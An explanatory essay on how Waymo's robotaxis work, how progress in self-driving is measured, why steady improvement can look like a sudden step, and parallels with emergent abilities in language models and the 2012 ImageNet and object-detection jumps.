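# Waymo's path to driverless service, and whether progress on hard perception tasks is gradual or sudden

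## How a robotaxi works and how its progress is measured

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with no human driver on board to take over. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, runs robotaxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas. Andrej Karpathy, who led the self-driving team at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had a perfect drive around Palo Alto in one of the project's cars "in 2014 or something like that." In a talk that Electrek (2025) covered, he put the ride in 2013 and recalled about 30 minutes on streets and highways without an intervention. But the public could not ride in a Waymo with an empty driver's seat until 2020, and then only in a suburb of Phoenix. By November 2026 the company was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua,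 2026).

Whether Waymo's cars improved suddenly or improved steadily with few visible results depends on what one measures, and the choice of measure depends on what the cars do.

### From sensors to steering

A robotaxi might be driving down a city street at 25 mph. A delivery van is stopped half in the lane ahead, and a cyclist just behind the van is about to swing left around it.

Cameras pick up color and detail, such as the van's hazard lights or the cyclist's outstretched arm. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance and shape of each object, day or night. Radar uses radio waves, measures speed directly from the shift in their frequency, and is less affected by rain and fog. The car also carries a detailed map that shows lane edges, curbs, stop lines and traffic lights, but not vehicles such as the van. The car finds its position by matching the sensor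 readings against this map.

Perception turns sensor readings into a list of what is around the car, such as a stationary van and a cyclist 50 feet ahead moving at 10 mph. In *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), Waymo calls the network that does this a sensor fusion encoder because it combines camera, lidar and radar inputs over time.

Prediction estimates what each road user will do next, which is rarely certain. The cyclist will probably swing out but may brake and wait behind the van, and there is a small chance of a fall. Planning then compares possible paths for the car against each of these possibilities. Holding speed is safe if the cyclist waits but could cause a serious crash if not. Braking hard protects the cyclist but risks a collision from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes that companies reported to California's Department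 of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from 2018 to 2022, according to a figure cited in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Usually the best plan is to ease off and stay behind until the cyclist is clear. The car repeats this cycle many times a second, so the plan changes almost at once if the cyclist wobbles.

Engineers once built a separate module for each of these jobs. Waymo has moved toward fewer, larger models, the company told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Some competitors go further and train one end-to-end model that maps sensor input to driving output. In Waymo's present design, a single "world decoder" does several of these jobs. It predicts what other road users will do, produces the map, generates the car's path and supplies signals for checking that path.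 A slower vision-language model, which processes images and text together, handles scenes that need interpretation.

### Why rare situations are the hard part

Robotaxis constantly encounter cyclists passing vans, and engineers have plenty of recorded examples to train on. Trouble comes from the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. In 2021, tiny rounding errors led a diagnostic check to register a Pony.ai test car as being in the wrong place. The driving system shut off, and the car hit a road divider. In 2023, activists discovered that they could immobilize a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its hood. In December 2025, a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times.

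An example with invented numbers shows why this takes so long to fix. Suppose there are 10,000 such oddities and a car meets each of them once in 10 million miles. It will meet one of them about every 1,000 miles, and fixing any single one removes only a ten-thousandth of the problem. A demonstration ride is too short to reveal much of this. Half an hour of driving covers perhaps 15 miles, and a car that failed on average once every 100 miles would finish about six out of seven such rides without a mistake.

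Rare events take a long time to encounter on the road, so developers simulate them. Waymo (2026) reports that its software has driven billions of miles in simulation. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic simulator built at the University of Michigan that makes dangerous acts more frequent, such as a cyclist swerving without warning, and then corrects for the higher frequency when it estimates the crash rate. Sun, Yan and colleagues estimate that this is between a thousand and a hundred thousand times faster than ordinary driving. But each dangerous act must already be in the simulator, with a trigger and a probability, and nobody had included a trigger for the cone on the hood.

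### Supervision and remote assistance

Driver assistance leaves a human in charge. The owner of a Tesla with "Full Self-Driving" must watch the road constantly, despite the feature's name. In testing, an employee called a safety driver watches the road from inside the car and can take control. In driverless operation, no one aboard has that job. Software that makes a bad mistake every few hundred miles can still be a pleasant driver-assistance product, because a person is there to catch its mistakes, but it would be dangerous in a driverless car. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argued on the podcast Cheeky Pint that cars that need supervision will never naturally evolve into robotaxis, while Tesla has bet that they will.

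Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. Robotaxis such as Waymo's are Level 4, which means that, within set limits, the system does all the driving and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something breaks. Those limits are the operating area (engineers say "operational design domain"), which covers the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the system is allowed to drive itself. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, the stage at which a company can run a paid driverless service. By June 2026, 36 companies held the permit for testing with a driver, six had at some point received the driverless testing permit, and three had received one for driverless deployment.

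Waymo has remote staff who answer queries from its driverless cars. *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern. The software sends a query about which lane the cones close, and a staff member looks at live camera feeds and answers. Staff can also mark a lane as closed or propose a path. The software controls the car throughout and can reject or delay their suggestions. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Waymo described a car that delayed taking a proposed route because a cyclist was about to enter that route.

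Remote assistance is too slow to help the cyclist beside the van. An answer takes seconds, and a car at 25 mph covers about 110 feet in three seconds. Waymo told Markey that remote assistance is not designed for real-time collision avoidance. Waymo's remote staff do not steer its cars, but Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

But a remote agent's advice can matter a great deal. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No," and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator,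 describes the sequence. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense," even if they are not full teleoperators. He is right that a person's judgment sometimes decides what the car does, but "driver" is a stretch, since the software handles everything that happens within a second or two. A ride that needed such help counts in the statistics like any other. For a long time, companies kept secret how often this happened. All seven that Senator Markey questioned declined to tell him, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

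### What the measures count

For years, the standard public measure of progress was how often a car had a disengagement, which is when the human takes over or the system hands back control during testing. California collected disengagement reports annually. In the reports released in February 2020, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). Despite these similar rates, Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023, while Waymo kept expanding.

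A cautious safety driver takes over more often than a bold one, and easy roads produce fewer takeovers than hard ones. When Nuro, another developer, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited the drop as evidence of unproven technology. That may be right, but Nuro might also have moved its tests to harder streets, and the figure alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct. California's disengagement reports also covered only driving under test permits, which left out most of Waymo's driving. The state dropped the reports on April 28, 2026. Companies must now report immobilizations instead, meaning stops in a live traffic lane that end only when a person retrieves or drives the car. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) applies this rule to commercial service too.

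Reliability, the average distance between failures, depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) covers the state's data for July to September 2026, when Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California. They stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. They had 201 collisions, counting any contact however minor, or about one every 166,000 miles. Both figures measure miles between failures for the same cars over the same three months, but the second is about 800 times the first.

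A crash rate is the number of crashes per mile driven, usually compared with the rate for human drivers in the same cities. This measure comes closest to what the public cares about, but serious crashes are so rare that collecting enough evidence takes a long time. A fleet that has driven a million miles can show almost nothing about a type of crash that happens once in ten million miles. By the time the fleet has driven enough, its software has changed, a point Bryan Reimer of MIT made to Sataua. Crash rates also leave out cars that illegally pass a school bus or block a fire engine, unless they hit something.

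Driverless miles measure how much exposure a system has had, but they include miles without riders, which made up 47.9% of Waymo's miles in that same California quarter. Paid rides indicate that people use the service, but they also vary with demand, fleet size and events unrelated to driving, such as the protests that held down ridership in Los Angeles in the summer of 2025. The number of cities served is the crudest of these measures because it counts every city equally, regardless of fleet size. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown with more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area and a few dozen in Denver.

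### Ability, permission and scale

Most confusion about whether driverless cars arrived gradually or suddenly comes from mixing up ability, permission and scale. Ability is how often the system fails. Permission is whether and where it may run without a driver, which both the company and the regulator decide. Scale is how many rides it gives. Any of these can stay the same while another changes suddenly.

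Waymo's ability, ridership and permission to operate changed in different ways in California in the third quarter of 2026. Its ability improved on one rough measure, as collisions per million miles fell from roughly 10 to 6, but rides fell by 3% from the quarter before. The state's Public Utilities Commission approved a Waymo filing effective August 14 (CPUC, 2026), and the territory that Waymo reports on grew from five counties to 18, although the cars drove no better that day than the day before. Permission can be withdrawn just as quickly, and in November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, though they continued to operate on other streets.

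The same independence is easier to follow in a made-up company:

| Year | Miles between failures | Driverless permit | Rides per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | no | 0 |
| 2 | 1,100 | no | 0 |
| 3 | 1,200 | no | 0 |
| 4 | 1,300 | yes | 500 |
| 5 | 1,400 | yes | 5,000 |
| 6 | 2,400 | yes | 5,000 |

A plateau is a period in which a stated measure barely improves. Rides are on a plateau in years 1 to 3, while reliability climbs by 100 miles a year. A step is a rise that is short and large compared with what came before. Rides rise in a step in year 4, when the permit arrives, although reliability improves by the usual 100 miles. In year 6 reliability rises in a step, perhaps because of a new training method, but rides stay flat because the company has run out of cars. A newspaper reader would have noticed the step in rides but not the one in reliability.

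A discontinuity is a jump in progress, measured by how many years of progress at the earlier pace it equals. The software gained 1,000 miles in year 6 after gaining 100 a year, which is a ten-year discontinuity. The launch in year 4 can't be measured this way, because rides had been at zero and there is no earlier pace to divide by.

The answer also depends on how one describes the earlier pace. Suppose reliability in successive years had been 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and then 32,000 miles. The last jump equals three years of progress at the earlier rate of one doubling a year, but about 19 years at the earlier average of 1,500 miles added a year. Doublings are the fairer unit if, as Karpathy told Patel, each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of effort.

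## Why steady improvement can look like a sudden step

If each doubling of reliability takes about the same effort, a company can improve its cars at a constant pace for years without offering a driverless service. When the cars become reliable enough, driverless rides begin, and people outside the company think there has been a breakthrough.

### A constant pace and a threshold

Let M(t) be the average number of miles a car drives between serious failures after t years of development. Let M0 be that number at the start, and d the doubling time, meaning the years the car takes to become twice as reliable. Then

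M(t) = M0 × 2^(t/d)

The usefulness threshold, U, is the reliability below which a company cannot run the car without a driver and above which it can. Setting M(t) equal to U and solving for t gives the time until launch:

T = d × log2(U / M0)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the starting point and the threshold, and d turns doublings into years.

A hypothetical company's cars start at 1,000 miles between serious failures, and that distance doubles every year. The company will remove the driver when the distance reaches 500,000 miles. That takes a 500-fold improvement, or log2(500) ≈ 8.97 doublings, so the company launches at the very end of its ninth year.

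| Years of development | Miles between serious failures | Driverless rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 6 | 64,000 | 0 |
| 8 | 256,000 | 0 |
| 9 | 512,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 5,000 |

The rides stay at zero for nine years and then take off, even though the cars' reliability doubles every year. A chart of reliability can also make this progress look sudden. The ninth year adds 256,000 miles to the reliability figure, slightly more than the first eight years combined, so on an ordinary axis the line looks flat and then shoots up. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same height, the line is straight.

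*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares this kind of progress to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows smoothly with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height nears one meter.

The launch date depends heavily on the doubling time. If reliability doubles every 18 months instead of every year, the invented company launches after 13.4 years, and if it doubles every two years, after 18. The threshold matters less, because a threshold twice as high requires only one more doubling. If reliability doubles every year, raising the threshold tenfold, to 5 million miles, delays the launch by 3.3 years. If a forecaster gets both wrong, and the doubling time is really two years and the threshold 5 million miles, a launch expected in nine years takes almost 25.

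Early test results do little to prevent such mistakes. After two years, a one-year doubling time gives 4,000 miles between failures and an 18-month doubling time gives about 2,500. Changing the test route could easily produce a gap that size. The threshold is also hard to know in advance, partly because it depends on how much risk regulators and the public will accept, and partly because some kinds of failure appear only after engineers have dealt with the more common ones.

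A real car is also more reliable on some kinds of road than others. Suppose the same software goes eight times as far between failures in a dry suburb with wide streets as in a dense city center. The software then reaches the threshold three doublings earlier in the suburb, and the company launches there years before it can launch downtown. Steady progress can therefore produce a series of steps, one for each place.

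The formula gives a launch date and nothing about how fast rides grow afterward. It also assumes a constant doubling time, which nothing guarantees.

### Long chains of decisions

Pass/fail tests also make steady improvement look sudden, even without a launch decision. A ride involves many decisions, and one bad decision can spoil it. If a car gets each decision right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets n decisions right with probability p^n. For 100 decisions, 99% accuracy on each gives a 37% chance of getting them all right (0.99^100), and 99.9% accuracy gives a 90% chance.

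| Error rate per decision | Chance of 100 correct decisions in a row |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |
| 0.125% | 88% |

Each row halves the error, so the underlying progress is steady. The pass rate starts near zero, rises from under 2% to 61% in three halvings, and then levels off as it approaches 100%. Real mistakes are not independent, since a camera blinded by fog will be wrong many times in a row. This clustering makes clean runs more common than the formula implies, but it doesn't change the general shape.

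The longer the test, the more accurate a car must be before its score rises. For a chain of 1,000 decisions, a car needs 99.9% accuracy to reach the same 37%. A demonstration ride of about 15 miles is a short chain. A car that fails every 15 miles on average finishes 37% of such rides cleanly, one that fails every 500 miles finishes 97%, and one that fails every 10,000 miles finishes 99.85%. The demonstration score is therefore nearly perfect once a car averages a few hundred miles between failures, and further improvement barely changes it. Karpathy's flawless half hour in about 2014 could have been in a car that was still a thousand times too unreliable to drive alone, so the years without a public service that followed are poor evidence that progress had stopped.

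### Why proof comes later than ability

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the policy research organization RAND, applied the chain formula to miles. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through the mile without one. A car then drives n miles without failure with probability R^n. If that probability is only 5% and the car manages it anyway, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is lower than F. For any confidence level C,

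C = 1 − R^n, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that their death rate was no higher. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the human death rate per mile, 0.0000000109. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

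Because ln(0.05) is about −3, showing with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in X miles takes about 3X miles of driving without one. By this rule, a perfect 15-mile demonstration shows only that the car probably averages more than five miles between failures.

A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles will probably see some deaths, however good it is, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out what a test needs when failures do occur. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, since (1.96/0.2)² = 96, and 96 deaths at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. Their results for three kinds of failure, all at 95% confidence, are as follows:

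| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If a car's fatality rate is only 5% better than the human one, the mileage needed to show it rises to 215 billion. Crashes are common enough to test, but the human crash rate is uncertain. One estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite puts the true rate at 382 per 100 million miles, about twice the 190 that drivers report.

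Fleets have grown since 2016. At the rate Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026, they would cover 275 million miles in about two years, but 11 billion miles would still take about 85 years.

A car that has just become good enough will usually fail a test of this kind. The invented company needs to show that its cars go at least 500,000 miles between serious failures, which by the rule of three means driving 1.5 million miles without one. A car that averages exactly 500,000 has only a 5% chance of doing that, because the test is designed to reject cars at the threshold. To have an 80% chance, the car must average about 6.7 million miles between failures, which is 13 times the threshold, or 3.7 more doublings. If a regulator required this proof, the company would have a good enough car in year nine but wouldn't have an 80% chance of passing until about year 13. It would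 also need time to drive the miles. As failures become rarer, each further improvement is harder to confirm.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer can prove a car's safety before launch by test driving alone. They recommended simulation and other test methods, pilot programs, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objected in a December 2025 post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Nobody builds a car without many precautions, the contributor wrote, so the sensible question is how much test driving adds to the confidence a developer already has. The objection is fair, and this approach can reduce the test miles needed by a developer with good prior evidence. But the contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the result depends heavily on how much confidence one had before the driving began.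 Two regulators with different starting assumptions could therefore look at the same record and license the same car years apart.

### The same dispute in language models

Nobody outside Waymo can re-score its past performance with a different measure of success, but researchers can do this with language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models in many sizes, and anyone who has the outputs can score them again. The models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Their average prediction error, called the loss, follows scaling laws, falling smoothly as model size, training data and computation increase. Yet on particular tasks, some models seem to acquire an ability all at once.

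In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, which they called emergent. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation. Scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations, the amount used to train a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10^23 operations. On a set of exams covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while the best models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

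A plateau in performance can end when a model gets larger. A test called Word in Context measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault and suggested a different one. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it comfortably beat chance, which showed that the design was adequate and GPT-3 had been too small.

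Wei and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their own evidence, which is that a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide gradual gains. When they checked six of the tasks, they found that the models' loss on the right answers had been improving even while the scores were near chance.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this caveat into a full explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a model's chance p of getting a single token right rises smoothly with size. If the task requires L correct tokens, the score is about p^L, the same formula as for the 100 decisions, so it stays low and then rises steeply. They tested this on four GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits when they gave credit only for completely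 correct answers, but the improvement was smooth when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also showed that a test with too few questions can miss a weak ability. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will probably score zero on a test of 100 sums. With more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

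Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of these jumps occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer's team also produced jumps themselves, using small image networks whose errors fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted a reconstructed image as a success only if its error fell below a well-chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. These results make a strong case that scoring caused many of the published jumps, but Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that language models might still gain some abilities abruptly.

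One reply from their critics was that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The right answer is 38, and giving partial credit for 37 makes little sense. Wei adds that a smooth measure is useful if it lets people predict the jump beforehand, and that nobody had shown this convincingly. Windows on Theory argues that real tasks often need many steps to go right, and that people may not know what the steps are until a system has done the whole task. In driving, too, a passenger needs the whole ride to go well, and a developer cannot list every skill a car will need before the car has met the situations that call for them. The launch of a driverless service can therefore be a real change in the world even if the software did not change suddenly.

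The other reply was that some jumps still appear when the measure is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and math word problems, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exam tests, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer, which is a smooth measure, and found the same turning point. After that point, scores climbed gradually, so the improvement started late but was not a sudden leap.

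A different theory accounts for both smooth averages and sudden individual gains. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills are needed far more often than others. If the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and the model learns the most common skills first, then the error remaining after n skills is proportional to n^−α. This is a smooth power law, even though each new skill lowers the error in a small jump.

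Michaud and colleagues built a toy version with 500 puzzles, some of which came up much more often than others. In each puzzle, the model had to work out whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd or an even number. The error on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, but because the drops came at different times, the average error fell smoothly. In real language models, the error on some tokens fell at one particular model size, but more typically it fell a little at several. The researchers said the sharp cases might be noise, because they had not trained several models of each size.

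Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their random starting point. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. The probability that a model gave to the right digit stayed very small, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. The jump came at a different moment in each run, earlier on average in larger models, and some small models never made it. At the same moment, the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied that attention pattern into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

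This is the best evidence so far of a real jump, because the jump appears even on a smooth measure and comes with a mechanism. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), lists both among the checks that strengthen a claim of emergence. But the models and skills were small, and the theory that models learn skill by skill is still unsettled. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn their skills gradually and in parallel, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the skill-by-skill theory usually underestimates how quickly error falls during training. In October 2026 the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

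The theory of many small skills is about language models, but it fits the many rare situations in driving rather well. Each fix sharply improves how the car handles one such situation but hardly changes overall reliability, so thousands of fixes add up to smooth improvement.

The theory also casts doubt on the constant doubling time. Suppose engineers fix situations at a steady rate, starting with the most common, and α is 0.4 as in the toy experiment. Miles between failures then double only when the number of fixed situations has grown 5.7-fold. The reliability reached after one year would double by year 5.7 and double again by year 32. To keep doubling every year, the company must find and fix rare situations ever faster, which takes more cars, more simulation or a method that fixes many of them at once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) draws a similar lesson for text,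 that going over the same data again does not supply new rare skills.

### Four explanations of a step

When rides, scores or launches rise suddenly, at least four different causes could be at work. Each would leave different traces in the records.

If steady gains crossed a threshold, miles between failures should rise at the same rate before and after the launch, measured on the same roads and with the same definition of a failure. The launch year should add about as much reliability as one earlier year did, with no discontinuity in the sense used earlier. Easier places should get the service before harder ones, and people with access to Waymo's data should have been able to guess the launch date to within a few years.

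**A new method replaced one that had reached its limits.** If this is the explanation, reliability itself should level off first, as more data and effort bring smaller and smaller gains. It should then jump, or begin to climb faster, within months of the change, on old routes as well as new ones. Many kinds of failure should become rarer at the same time. Competitors that adopt the method should improve too, while those that keep the old one should remain stuck. The usual example is AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012. A straight line on the chart does not rule out new methods, since a company that changes its software every year could produce one through many modest inventions.

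**Permission or money arrived.** If this caused the step, rides should jump on the date of a permit, a funding round or a delivery of cars, while failures per mile continue on their earlier trend. Services should start at different times in places with different rules, even where the driving is equally hard. The step should also be easy to reverse, as California's November freeway ban on Waymo's driverless cars was. Money can also improve the software by paying for more test miles and computation, but that would appear later, as a gradual change in the trend.

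**The task or the measure changed.** If so, the step should appear in one measure but not in others, and it should disappear when someone rescores the old records by the new rule, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with GPT-3's arithmetic answers. Changing the mix of roads is enough to create a step. Suppose a car drives 1,000 miles between failures in the city and 50,000 on freeways. If it splits its miles evenly, it averages about 2,000 miles between failures. If the company raises the freeway share to 90%, the average rises to about 8,500 with no change to the software.

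These causes can overlap. A crossed threshold is especially hard to distinguish from a new permit, because a company tends to apply for permission when it thinks its cars are ready, so the two dates fall close together. The most useful cases for telling them apart are companies that held a permit for years before removing the driver, or that got a permit, removed the driver and then had to put the driver back.

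## Image and speech recognition: two perception tasks that improved abruptly

Image recognition and speech recognition are the usual examples of a new method replacing one that had reached its limits. Researchers in both fields scored their programs on shared public tests before and after the change, so anyone can check how little the scores were improving beforehand and how much they jumped.

### Features designed by hand

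Until 2012, the best programs for recognizing objects in photographs worked in two stages. The first used a fixed procedure to turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features. The best-known procedures, SIFT and HOG, divide the picture into small blocks and record the strength of the edges in each direction within each block. A lamppost gives mostly vertical edges, while a bicycle wheel gives edges in every direction. In the second stage, a classifier learned from labeled examples which lists of numbers go with which objects.

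Only the second stage, the classifier, learned from labeled pictures. Engineers had written the recipe for the first stage, and it stayed the same however many pictures they collected. More pictures could improve the classifier, but they could not recover information that the recipe discarded, such as how an ear, an eye and a muzzle fit together in a dog's face. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) compared SIFT and HOG to cells in the first visual area of the primate brain and pointed out that recognition happens several stages later.

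The main public test for image recognition was ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. A program could make five guesses about each test picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

The 2010 winner, a team led by the electronics company NEC, had an error of 28.2%. A Xerox team won in 2011 with 25.8%. Both used hand-designed features. In 2012 the Xerox team did slightly worse, at 27.1%, and the best entry that still used hand-designed features, from the University of Tokyo, reached 26.2%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists these results and notes that the organizers replaced some of the categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests,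 adding many breeds of dog, which are hard to tell apart. The old methods may therefore have improved a little in 2012 without the scores showing it. Three contests are also a short record from which to conclude that progress had stalled.

### What AlexNet changed

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error of 16.4%, almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Three researchers at the University of Toronto had entered it under the name SuperVision. The test set had 100,000 pictures, so luck cannot explain the gap. Russakovsky and colleagues put the 99.9% confidence interval at 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up.

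AlexNet is a convolutional neural network, which has no fixed recipe. The picture passes through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer below. Training adjusts the numbers inside all the filters together, so the features improve with more examples. The first layer of such a network ends up detecting edges and color contrasts, roughly as the hand-written recipes did, but the network also has several later stages that engineers had never managed to write by hand. In their version of the network, Girshick and colleagues found units in a higher layer that responded to dog faces, text or red blobs.

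People usually credit AlexNet's success to a deep network, graphics processors to train it quickly, and a much larger set of labeled pictures. All three were available before 2012. Convolutional networks were widely used in the 1990s before going out of fashion. Every contestant had had the same million-odd labeled pictures since 2010, and a University of Amsterdam team had trained a conventional classifier on a graphics processor in 2011. The Toronto team combined them. Their network had 60 million parameters, too many to fit reliably with a small labeled set, and training it on a large one took more computation than ordinary processors could comfortably supply. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it relies less on memorizing its examples. AlexNet was new to the contest, but it was also an old idea that became useful once data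 and computing had grown enough.

The change of categories did not cause the jump in accuracy. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017 reprint) reports that the network had an error rate of 17.0% on the pictures from the 2010 contest, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner.

Other teams switched almost at once. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and the error kept falling:

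| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Halvings of error since previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 0.13 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 0.65 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 0.49 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 0.80 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 0.91 |

Measured in halvings, the error fell less in 2012, the year of AlexNet, than in either 2014 or 2015. By this measure, 2012 was the first year of a much faster trend. The error fell by about 0.73 halvings a year from 2012 to 2015, compared with 0.13 between the first two contests.

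In that time the programs also overtook people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes an informal trial in which five untrained people took the test, with a median error of 19%. AlexNet was the first contest entry to do better. An expert who had practiced on hundreds of pictures had an error of 5.1%, and ResNet had a lower error three years after AlexNet. The 2017 winner had an error of 2.25%. The organizers then retired the classification contest because its job was "essentially done," as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts it.

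### Finding objects as well as naming them

A self-driving car has to find and locate every object in view, not just label the whole image. This task is called object detection, and for years researchers measured it on PASCAL VOC, a contest that began in 2005 and had 20 categories, including people, cars, bicycles, dogs and bottles. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. The contest's measure, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is averaged over the categories. It is high when a detector finds most of the objects and its most confident boxes are correct.

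Girshick and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that performance on this test "has plateaued in the last few years." Between 2010 and 2012, researchers had made small gains by combining systems and slightly modifying successful ones. On the 2010 test images, the most popular hand-designed detector scored 33.4 and the leading system 40.4.

The Berkeley system, R-CNN, scored 53.7. It picks out about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object, stretches each one to a standard size, and runs it through a network like AlexNet to get its features. A separate classifier for each category then scores the region. PASCAL VOC had too few labeled pictures to train a large network from scratch, so the team trained it on ImageNet first and then adjusted it on the smaller set. On the 2007 test pictures, R-CNN raised the score from 33.7 to 58.5, and using a deeper network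 from 2014 raised it to 66.0.

Another comparison was close to a controlled experiment, because R-CNN and a hand-designed system from Amsterdam used the same method to pick regions. The Amsterdam system scored 35.1 on the 2010 pictures, while R-CNN scored 50.2 even without its final step, which corrects the position of the boxes. Most of the gain therefore came from using a neural network instead of a hand-designed method to describe each region.

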